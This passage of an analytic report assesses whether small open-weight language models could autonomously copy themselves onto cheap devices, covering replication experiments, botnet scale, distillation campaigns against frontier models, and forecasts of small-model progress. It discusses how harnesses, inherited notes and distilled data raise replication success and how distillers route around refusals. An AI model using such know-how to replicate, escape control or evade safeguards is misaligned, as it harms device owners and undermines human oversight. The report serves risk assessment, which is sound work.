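The model succeeded on eight types of hardware, but not on every attempt. Its success rate at set-up was 45%, according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report from volny.centrum.cz. The rate rose to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its debugging notes to the next.

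These notes made a large difference without changing the model's parameters. If a chain needed eight set-ups in a row, with one attempt at each, fewer than 1 chain in 500 would finish at a 45% success rate per set-up, compared with about a quarter at 84%. Real agents can retry, so both estimates are too low, but they help explain how a model can do well at single steps and almost never complete a sequence.

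Notes are most useful when the next machine resembles one that an earlier copy has already worked on, a limitation the average doesn't show. They would therefore help more in a large botnet (a network of hijacked devices) made up of a few popular products than in a varied collection of household equipment.

### Fifteen television boxes

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman ran the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on 15 unbranded Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The boxes had between 1 and 4 gigabytes of memory, so none could hold the model alone. The researchers split it by hand, putting two layers on each box. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

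At that speed, an agent would need nearly 11 minutes to write each 250-token turn. The 15-turn nginx run would take almost three hours, not counting the time to read the computer's output. volny.centrum.cz gives set-up times of 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. These times are long, but they fit Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a replicator might take days to double in number.

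Splitting a model also makes it fragile, because every token has to pass through all 15 boxes. If each box were switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available at once only 46% of the time. A practical version would need spare boxes and a way to swap them in when others drop out.

The experiment does support the claim that cheap devices can together run a fairly capable model. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, mostly television boxes like these. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined output would be at most that of about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre graphics cards. By Palisade's figures, renting that much computing power costs roughly $100 to $160 an hour, so an attacker who wanted only computing power could get it far more easily that way. The advantage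 of the boxes would be that no single company could switch them off.

Defenders could still slow the spread. When internet providers quarantined customers with devices infected by Mirai, an earlier botnet, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers were not notified. If infections halved at a constant rate, quarantine cut their number in half about every four days. That might outpace a replicator that doubles every week, but not one that doubles every two or three days.

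### A chain that only the largest model completed

Zhou and Freeman also tested replication from machine to machine. They started an agent in an isolated network of eight simulated Android devices. The agent had to reach the other devices, transfer the files, get a model running on each and continue from there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, covered all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

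Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but this made no meaningful difference. Zhou and Freeman say that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps separately but make mistakes when doing them in sequence.

GLM-5.2 didn't replicate itself either. It takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and sent instructions to the simulated devices, which received copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. If the server had gone offline, only Llama would have remained, and nothing in the test suggests that it could have continued without GLM-5.2.

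The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the critics' main objection, which is that the experiments don't show self-replication because they were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere. Tom's Hardware similarly concludes that the tests show that a very large model can direct a simplified replication sequence and that a small model can set up another model, but not that a small model can replicate by itself.

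The critics are right about this, and Anthropic had conceded most of it in the original post. The entry points to the devices were open and required no login, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. They also accept that the models able to complete the sequence are still too large for the devices. Their warning about this gap closing depends on a projection that small models could match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026.

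The table sets out which model made the decisions in each test, what it copied and how it got in.

| Test | Model making the decisions | What it copied | Entry to the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | Itself | Already granted | 5 and 9 of 10 trials |
| Palisade | Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | One planted weakness | 33% of runs |
| Palisade | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | One planted weakness | 81% of runs |
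| Guan and colleagues, network | 2025 open-weight model | The worm's program | Planted weaknesses | 20.4 of 33 machines |
| Guan and colleagues, graphics cards | The same | Program and model | Counted separately | 68.8% of attempts |
| Zhou and Freeman, set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Not part of the test | 8 of 9 hardware types |
| Zhou and Freeman, network | GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Open, no login | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |

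Qwen3.6-27B, tested by Palisade, is the only model in the table with 30 billion parameters or fewer that broke into a machine and installed itself there. Both the original machine and the target were data-centre hardware with an 80-gigabyte graphics card. The only model under 10 billion parameters was tested just on installation.

### Information or judgement

Guan and colleagues hypothesise that small models lack information more than judgement. As an illustration, they describe a model that identifies a particular weakness in a web server but can't write the command to exploit it because it doesn't know the exact syntax. A harness can supply the syntax when the model needs it.

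Their best evidence comes from three extra machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, so it couldn't have memorised anything about them. With published information to read, the model took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three weaknesses, a single document was enough, and 28 of 40 attempts succeeded. Anthropic's notes are further evidence, since adding these records of what earlier copies had learned was enough to raise a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate by 16 to 39 points.

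But the worm's harness also made some of the decisions. A separate step reviewed each plan and threw out anything that had already failed. Automatic checks stopped the agent from moving on when it mistook a failed attempt to gain access for a success. Another mechanism forced it to drop approaches that weren't working, because the model otherwise persisted with badly flawed ones. The model therefore seems to have lacked more than information. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that a mid-sized model's judgement is good enough when a carefully designed program corrects its worst recurring mistakes.

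The worm's failures don't fit neatly under either heading. In 66% of its failed attempts to take control of a machine, the agent identified the right weakness and chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code. For example, some code had mismatched quotation marks, and in other cases an early stage worked but the agent failed to pass its result to the next. In another 25% of failed attempts, the agent knew what kind of weakness to look for but couldn't locate it. Most of these errors look like failures of precision, which a model can make even when it has all the relevant facts.

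The adviser's failure to help much in Anthropic's test is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If small models lacked only information, a larger model that could answer their questions should have helped a good deal. But to benefit from an adviser, a model has to notice that it is stuck, work out what it doesn't know and ask a useful question. Small models may be poor at all of this, just as the search agents described earlier often failed to notice that an answer was missing. The small models completed the sequence when GLM-5.2 was in charge, so the larger model's help was useful when they didn't have to ask for it.

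The two studies suggest that missing facts handicap a model but are fairly easy to supply. Keeping track of a long task and abandoning a bad plan seem harder, and a larger model or a purpose-built harness currently does much of both.

### What this implies for training

If the models mainly lack information, training them on a frontier agent's trajectories may be an inefficient remedy, because facts about software go out of date and a document is much easier to replace than a model's parameters. Guan and colleagues accordingly argue that harness design limits these agents more than the model's raw ability does. They criticise earlier assessments of open-weight models for relying on simple harnesses or treating specialised fine-tuning as the main way to bring out dangerous abilities.

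If an ordinary small model with good notes and tools could do much of what people fear from a specially trained one, specialists would be less important, but that wouldn't be reassuring. Anyone who tested the ordinary model without those notes and tools would underestimate it.

Training should help more with precision. Trajectories record agents writing correct commands, reading their output and carrying results forward at every turn, and terminal specialists have made large gains on harmless tasks of this sort. Guan and colleagues cite a more relevant experiment by Wei and colleagues, which used only eight hours of computing on an H100 to improve a 32-billion-parameter model's performance on cybersecurity tasks by more than 40% in relative terms. The methods included better prompts and training on the model's own attempts. The experiment didn't test replication.

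Judgement over a long run is the least certain case. Hu and colleagues' model learned from examples to notice more of the mistakes it inherited, but it still missed nearly two thirds of them. Small models in Anthropic's test failed when they had to combine steps, where an overlooked mistake does the most damage. A specialist trained on successful runs could therefore become very good at each stage and still fail to complete the whole process.

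Palisade considers it plausible that fine-tuning or a better harness would raise its success rates and further lower the hardware requirement, but it tested neither. A fair test of a specialist would have to separate the effects of the two. Comparing a trained 9-billion-parameter model with the 45% that an untrained one achieves on its own wouldn't be enough. The untrained model would also need the inherited notes that Anthropic tested, and with those it already reaches as much as 84% on set-up.

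## Where trajectories come from and what restricts their use

Training a replication specialist would require trajectories from a teacher that can already do the task. These must at least include the teacher's actions on successful runs. Its written reasoning and token probabilities would also help.

Companies with closed models usually withhold each model's output probabilities and most of its reasoning. They can't hide an agent's actions in the same way, because the user's computer often has to carry them out. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see a model's final responses, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with tools.

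### Collections of harmless trajectories

Researchers have recorded many harmless trajectories. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, collected 15,885 successful runs of simulated customer service for a shop and 1,986 of travel planning. The table lists these alongside collections from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Kind of task | Trajectories | Teacher | Open-weight teacher? |
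|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal work, including adapted mathematics and coding problems (NVIDIA) | about 490,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes |
| Web research (*RE-TRAC*) | 104,000 samples | GLM-4.7 | Yes |
| Mixed agent tasks (*OpenThoughts-Agent*) | 100,000 | GLM-4.7 | Yes |
| Customer service for a shop (Penaloza and colleagues) | 15,885 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes |
| Mathematics and factual questions (Cao and colleagues) | 6,000 before filtering | GPT-4.1 | No |
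| Travel planning (Penaloza and colleagues) | 1,986 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes |

The largest collections here all came from open-weight teachers. Penaloza and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.1 because it is open and its reasoning is visible.

Later projects can reuse such data. Ivison and colleagues, for example, tested student models trained on existing collections. A builder may therefore not need access to a teacher model for ordinary terminal skills.

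None of the collections in the table is about replication. Software set-up and terminal work overlap with parts of replication, but recording the other parts would require a teacher model that can do them and does not refuse.

### What the terms of service forbid

Anthropic's terms of service prohibit harvesting Claude's responses to train other models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that using Claude to develop competing models violates its terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic calls this restriction standard across the industry.

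Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when others distil them without permission. A contract forbidding this can deter a business that has a reputation and assets to lose. It is a much weaker deterrent to someone using a false name, and an AI system acting on its own would have no reason to care about it.

In June 2026, Anthropic started to enforce the rule on competing models through Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. The model became less helpful, without notice, when someone used it to develop frontier AI. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers complained about the secrecy, and within days the company said it would visibly redirect flagged requests to a weaker model instead.

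### What companies allege about large-scale distillation

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic also accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. It counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories and had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

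| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
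| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

Each trajectory contains many exchanges. Terminal runs in Ivison and colleagues' samples averaged 15 to 44 turns, and each turn is roughly one request and one reply. At that rate, NVIDIA's 490,000 trajectories would contain 7 to 22 million exchanges, about the scale of MiniMax's alleged campaign. The 1,200 trajectories that trained the *FACET* specialists would contain 18,000 to 53,000 exchanges.

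The campaigns mostly targeted the skills that agents use. MiniMax's focused on coding and tool use, and Moonshot's also covered agents that operate computers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the June letter described a campaign focused on software engineering and agentic reasoning. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

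Anthropic says it identified the February campaigns with high confidence from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the allegations to argue for restrictions on chip exports. But OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek and other Chinese firms in a February memo to a US House committee, SiliconANGLE reports.

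Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. Zhipu also did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Anthropic named it again in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Companies often miss a reporter's deadline, so the lack of an immediate response is not evidence either way.

Even if the counts are right, they measure what the laboratories collected, not how much their models learned from it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of that benefit as the core question. The accused companies also have researchers, money and data-centre hardware, and Anthropic notes that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence about what a lone builder could do, and weaker still about what an AI system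 could do without human help.

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Qwen3.6-27B was the small model that copied itself in Palisade's replication tests, and Qwen3.5-9B was the one that set up a model on eight types of hardware in Anthropic's. Both counted as ordinary models without special training. If the allegation is true and applies to these sizes, both models may already have learned partly from a frontier agent, and specialist training on similar trajectories might add less than otherwise expected.

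The 151 million exchanges can't account for Qwen3.6-27B's results, however. Anthropic's count starts in May, the month Palisade published its tests, so any contribution from Claude must have come from earlier data.

### Hidden reasoning, refusals and monitoring

Companies put much of their effort into protecting their models' reasoning. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the original.

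OpenAI hides its models' reasoning too. In the company's own automated tests, attempts to recover the hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.

A single request made for distillation can look ordinary, so Anthropic monitors for large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts. It blocks requests and bans accounts that it links to distillation, and it can require proof of identity from users it suspects.

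Refusals can protect particular subjects from distillation, but a developer can switch to the provider with the weakest safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to two other models, including an older Anthropic model, because it judged their safeguards weaker.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. That range is wide, since a 90% cut leaves ten times as much data as a 99% cut.

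The Straits Times reports that Anthropic counted only reasoning tokens, which distillers now extract at between a tenth and a hundredth of the earlier rate. This doesn't mean that answers and actions have become equally hard to collect. The count includes only harvesting that Anthropic knows about, and no outside group has published a measurement to compare it with.

Still, the safeguards seem to have a real effect. Anthropic says that its classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use, and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away significant revenue.

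A cut of this size most hinders a laboratory that wants millions of examples on every subject. A narrow specialist model needs far fewer, and 1% of 151 million exchanges is still about 1.5 million. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to whether someone could collect enough data for one skill.

Tests of such defences may also stop too early. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the student is trained further.

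### Learning from actions alone

Penaloza and colleagues directly measured how much a student loses when it is trained without its teacher's reasoning. They recorded DeepSeek-V3.1 with its reasoning, then trained some students on the full records and others on the same records with the reasoning removed. The standard method in their comparison was fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Their own method, privileged information distillation, gives the model information about the teacher's actions during training and teaches it to work without that information afterwards.

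The table shows the percentage of new tasks that Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters completed. The new method has several versions, and the figures are for the one Penaloza and colleagues found most stable.

| Training | Travel, 4 billion | Shop, 4 billion | Travel, 8 billion | Shop, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 5.0 | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Standard method, no reasoning | 23.3 | 17.6 | 31.3 | 23.5 |
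| Standard method, with reasoning | 26.4 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| Privileged information distillation, no reasoning | 33.8 | 22.6 | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| Teacher, 671 billion | 45.0 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 51.3 |

With the standard method, hiding the reasoning lowered the students' scores by one to six points. Privileged information distillation recovered nearly all of that loss, and sometimes more than all of it. Its lead on travel planning is uncertain, because those scores varied by about seven points between repeated runs. Even so, students can evidently learn without seeing the reasoning, though less easily.

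The students still fell short in other respects. The larger one came within four points of its teacher on travel planning but was 21 points behind on the shop tasks. On airline customer service, which none of the students had trained on, it scored 7.3%, compared with 6.4% before training and 40.0% for the teacher. No method that Penaloza and colleagues tried raised the 8-billion-parameter model above 14% there, with or without the reasoning. The unfamiliar task was the bigger obstacle, as in the experiments with changed tools and rules.

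### Harmful ability from permitted answers

A model that refuses dangerous requests still answers harmless ones, and a student may learn something dangerous from those. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this in chemistry. They trained open-weight models on a frontier model's harmless answers, then scored them on eight dangerous tasks. Their measure is the share of the gap to the frontier model that training closed:

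$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before training}}{\text{unrestricted frontier model} - \text{student before training}}$$

On a scale where 0% means the student learned nothing and 100% means it caught up completely, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model taught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.8%, and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 24.7%. Training on textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers gave little improvement or made the model worse, so most of the gain came from the frontier model's answers.

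With Claude Opus 4, a newer teacher, the larger student's figure rose to 71.1%, but Kaunismaa and colleagues measured the gap against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The student therefore came fairly close to the previous year's frontier model and was probably further from its own teacher.

Safeguards did limit the student's gains. In a separate comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, the larger student recovered 50.9% of the gap when trained on harmful answers and 33.7% when trained on harmless ones, so restricting it to harmless material removed about a third of the benefit. Using a newer teacher improved the result by more than that.

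An AI judge produced the scores by comparing written answers. It agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs they both assessed, but it lowered the score for only about half of the planted mistakes. The measured gains may therefore be larger than the gains in practice for work where one mistake can ruin the result.

The study didn't run any agents, so applying its results to replication takes some care. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its own research, where student models gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contained little about those subjects. Refusals may be even less effective at keeping students from learning parts of replication than they were for chemistry. Installing a model on a new computer takes much the same commands whether or not the owner has agreed to it, and a teacher has no reason to refuse when the owner has agreed. A safeguarded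 teacher can still refuse to demonstrate breaking into the computer.

### Teachers that nobody can withdraw

Nearly all these restrictions depend on the developer hosting the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight teacher, its developer can't see their requests, close their account, hide the reasoning or take the model back. They can also read the token probabilities, which makes the standard form of on-policy distillation possible. A licence may forbid some uses, but it has the same weakness as terms of service.

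The need for hardware restores some control, because many users would have to run a large teacher on rented servers, where the cloud company could monitor their use. But several companies can offer the same model, and users with enough hardware of their own don't need any of them.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so a builder who relied on them would have a weaker teacher. That may not matter much, since GLM-4.7 was a better teacher than the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex in Raoof and colleagues' comparison. GLM-5.2, the one model that completed Anthropic's simplified replication sequence, has open weights, so restrictions on closed models can't keep that level of skill out of a student's training data.

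Abilities may also pass from closed models to open ones. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu distilled the cybersecurity skills of leading US models while developing GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune, a US assessment centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. If the allegation is true, the closed models' safeguards no longer restricted the use of those distilled skills once GLM-5.3's weights were public.

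The developer of an open-weight model therefore has most of its influence before release. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers test beforehand how much dangerous ability their model could gain from a frontier model's answers, and allow for future frontier models being better. That allowance is difficult to estimate, because people will still be able to train the released model on answers from frontier models that don't exist yet.

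## What specialisation adds compared with waiting for better general models

Small models can get better at replication without anyone training them for it. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy, but its successor, a general-purpose model of the same size, sometimes did. Someone who wanted a small replicator could therefore train a specialist or wait for a better general model. The value of the training depends on how many months of waiting it saves.

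### How far small and open-weight models lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, with the best models of any size. The smaller models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

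Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. The lag is probably longer still on ordinary household hardware, because the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, two to four times as much as most cards in the Steam survey.

Epoch AI's 2026 updates cover open-weight models of any size. Since January 2026, the best of them have been four months behind the closed frontier on average, up from about three months in October 2025. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for a replicator that has to break into machines.

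Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures how far each open-weight model lags behind closed ones. He counts the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights were published. For the scores, he uses a fixed version of the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* describes as an estimate of general capability across its tests.

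Most leading open-weight models were two to six months behind on release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his December 2026 figures. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. A lag measured at release soon goes out of date. On 3 December, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind.

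The measured lag of open models depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, even without meaning to, so the private results are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

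For small models that run on household hardware, Epoch AI's older estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag is still more relevant than the four-month figure. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so hardly anyone who downloads it can run it.

### Anthropic's projection for the end of 2026

GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's replication sequence by itself, is far too large for the devices in the test. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Anthropic as saying that for now "the floor and the ceiling do not cross", meaning that replication requires more ability (the floor) than a model small enough for the devices can have (the ceiling).

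Anthropic used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to project the progress of small models, Tom's Hardware reports. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, as Anthropic assumed, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small models that can replicate autonomously might follow soon after, according to WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026).

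The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. This goes further than the wording La Nouvelle Tribune quotes, which is only about reaching a level of capability.

Epoch AI's published figures are enough for a rough version of the calculation:

$$\text{months to wait} = \frac{\text{target score} - \text{current score}}{\text{points gained per month}}$$

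- The target is the score of GPT-5.4, 156.1. Epoch AI's data to May 2026 has no score for GLM-5.2, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* places it level with GPT-5.4 on a different index.
- The current score is 144.9, for the hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in February 2026. That model is slightly over the size limit.
- The rate is 14 points a year, which is how fast Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced since September 2024. Small models may improve at a different rate.

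The gap of 11.2 points then takes 9.6 months to close, and a small model catches up in mid-December 2026. This agrees with Anthropic's date, but the precision is misleading. Epoch AI gives a range of 141.0 to 151.4 for the Qwen model's score, and that range alone means the catch-up date could fall anywhere from June 2026 to March 2027.

Points are also hard to convert into months. Epoch AI equates the four-month lag of open-weight models with 8 index points. It compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Scores jump when new models are released, so the same number of points can correspond to quite different waits.

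Other methods give later dates. If the model size needed for a given score keeps halving about every three and a half months, shrinking from GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters to 30 billion would take 4.6 halvings, or 16 months from its release in about mid-June 2026. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on running models at home, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2's ability in roughly 18 months.

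| Basis for the estimate | When a small model matches GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's projection | End of 2026 |
| Index points, as calculated above | December 2026, or anywhere from June 2026 to March 2027 |
| Epoch AI's lag for gaming cards, counted from GPT-5.4's release | September 2026 to March 2027 |
| Halving of model size | October 2027 |
| Osman's forecast | About the end of 2027 |

The halving calculation may give too late a date, because it counts all of GLM-5.2's parameters, and very large models often use only some of them for each token. The earlier dates may be too soon, because they all rely on benchmark scores, and small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in actual use. A small model might therefore match GLM-5.2's score around the turn of the year but need considerably longer to match its ability.

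### Using a general index as a stand-in

A small model that matched GLM-5.2's index score wouldn't necessarily be able to replicate. An index averages many kinds of test, and small models do much better on some than on others. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared 16 open-weight models with GPT-5 on tool-use tasks of increasing difficulty. The open-weight models were better than GPT-5 at following instructions without tools and equal to it at using a single tool. GPT-5's clearest advantage was in long-horizon planning, where an agent has to respect the same constraints throughout a task.

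Anthropic's small models had the same weakness when they had to combine steps. If small models gain index points mostly on short tasks, they could reach the target score with this problem largely unsolved.

The target could also be too high. GLM-5.2 succeeded and the other open-weight models failed, so the test could require any level of ability between that of the best model that failed and GLM-5.2's. If the required level is well below GLM-5.2's, a small model could complete the sequence before it matches GLM-5.2 overall. A specialist might complete it with a much lower index score than either GLM-5.2 or the best model that failed, since the index mostly measures things a specialist doesn't need.

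### Whether a small model has caught up

It isn't clear that any model of 30 billion parameters or fewer had reached GLM-5.2's level by early December 2026. The nearest check is from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, six weeks before Anthropic's report. On 1 September, the best open-weight model that fits on one graphics card scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 52.6, and the leading model of any kind scored about 63.

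The gap of nearly 13 points between models that run on one card and models that run on one server suggests that small models still had a long way to go. The gap may be wider for household hardware, since "one card" can mean a large data-centre card. One example in the same article needs a card with at least 180 gigabytes of memory.

Newer scores are hard to compare with these because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index. One possible candidate is a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8, which Alibaba had released under an open licence by early September, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Repeating Anthropic's eight-device test with the newest small models would be much more informative than this release or a high index score, neither of which would settle the question.

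### OpenAI's worst-case test

The projections above are for ordinary models. The closest evidence of what a model gains from deliberate training in a dangerous skill comes from OpenAI. Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them by fine-tuning.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model from April 2025, which was below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

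OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, with about 120 billion parameters, stayed below "High" in both areas even though OpenAI used its best training methods. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

The comparison with o3 gives a rough upper limit on how much the training helped. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.3 and the ordinary gpt-oss-120b 140.8, a gap of five to six months at the frontier's rate of improvement. If o3's lead in biology and cybersecurity was about the same size, a leading laboratory's deliberate training added the equivalent of less than half a year of progress. That assumption is very uncertain, because a general index can easily overstate or understate a model's strength in one field.

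OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release the model and used these results in deciding to do so. But it was well equipped to train the model, and few outsiders could have done better at the time. The result is harder to apply to replication, partly because the model was four times the size limit for a small model in this report. Dangerous biology also probably depends more on stored facts than software set-up does, so specialist training might achieve more for replication.

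In published research, specialist security models have beaten larger general models, but those general models often dated from 2024. For example, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model in *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) outperformed earlier systems that mostly ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found that the gains of domain-specific systems were largely confined to narrow kinds of task.

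### Converting a specialist's gain into months

Harmless benchmarks allow a more direct estimate, provided that ordinary models of about the same size have taken the same test:

$$\text{months saved} = \frac{\text{specialist's gain in points}}{\text{points that general models gain per month}}$$

In Ivison and colleagues' terminal tests, Qwen3-8B scored 1.1% without extra training, and Qwen3.5-9B, released about ten months later, scored 20.5%. General models of this size thus gained 19.4 points in ten months, or 1.94 a month. Training Qwen3-8B on existing collections of trajectories raised its score by up to 9 points, equivalent to between four and five months of general progress (9 ÷ 1.94 ≈ 4.6).

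This estimate rests on several assumptions:

- General progress is steady. In reality it came as a single jump when Alibaba released the new model.
- The newer model's gain is general. Alibaba probably trained it on agent tasks too, so some of the "waiting" was specialisation by someone else.
- The specialist gets the best available data. The 9 points are for the most successful collection, and others added less.
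- Training takes no time. If it took two months to collect trajectories and train the student, the head start would shrink to less than three.
- The gain carries over to computers unlike those in the benchmark, which the experiments with changed tools give reason to doubt.

The same conversion can be applied to a newer starting model, Qwen3.5-9B. *FACET* raised its score by 8.3 points, equivalent to about 4.3 months. Training on the least suitable of the existing collections lowered its score by 10 points, a setback of about five months.

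Epoch AI's scores for three related models on GPQA Diamond provide a check on a very different kind of test. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% in September 2024. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of that size on the output of its much larger R1, and the resulting model scored 62% in January 2025. Qwen3 32B, the next general model in the family, scored 66.8% at the end of April 2025. The general models therefore gained 19.8 points in 7.4 months. At that rate, the 15-point gain from training on R1's output equals 5.6 months of general progress.

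In practice the student's lead was shorter. The student was released four months after Qwen2.5, and Qwen3, a newer general model, overtook it about three months later. Qwen3 could also reason at length before answering, which had been the student's main advantage. Specialists can lose their lead quickly when general models adopt the same methods.

Replication may follow a different timetable from either benchmark. In Palisade's tests, Claude's success rate rose from 16% to 81% between two versions released less than three months apart. A specialist trained in that interval to fix the same weakness would have had little time to be useful. Progress on the whole task can stall for a long time at one difficult step and then come all at once, so the average gain in points per month is a poor guide to when that jump will happen.

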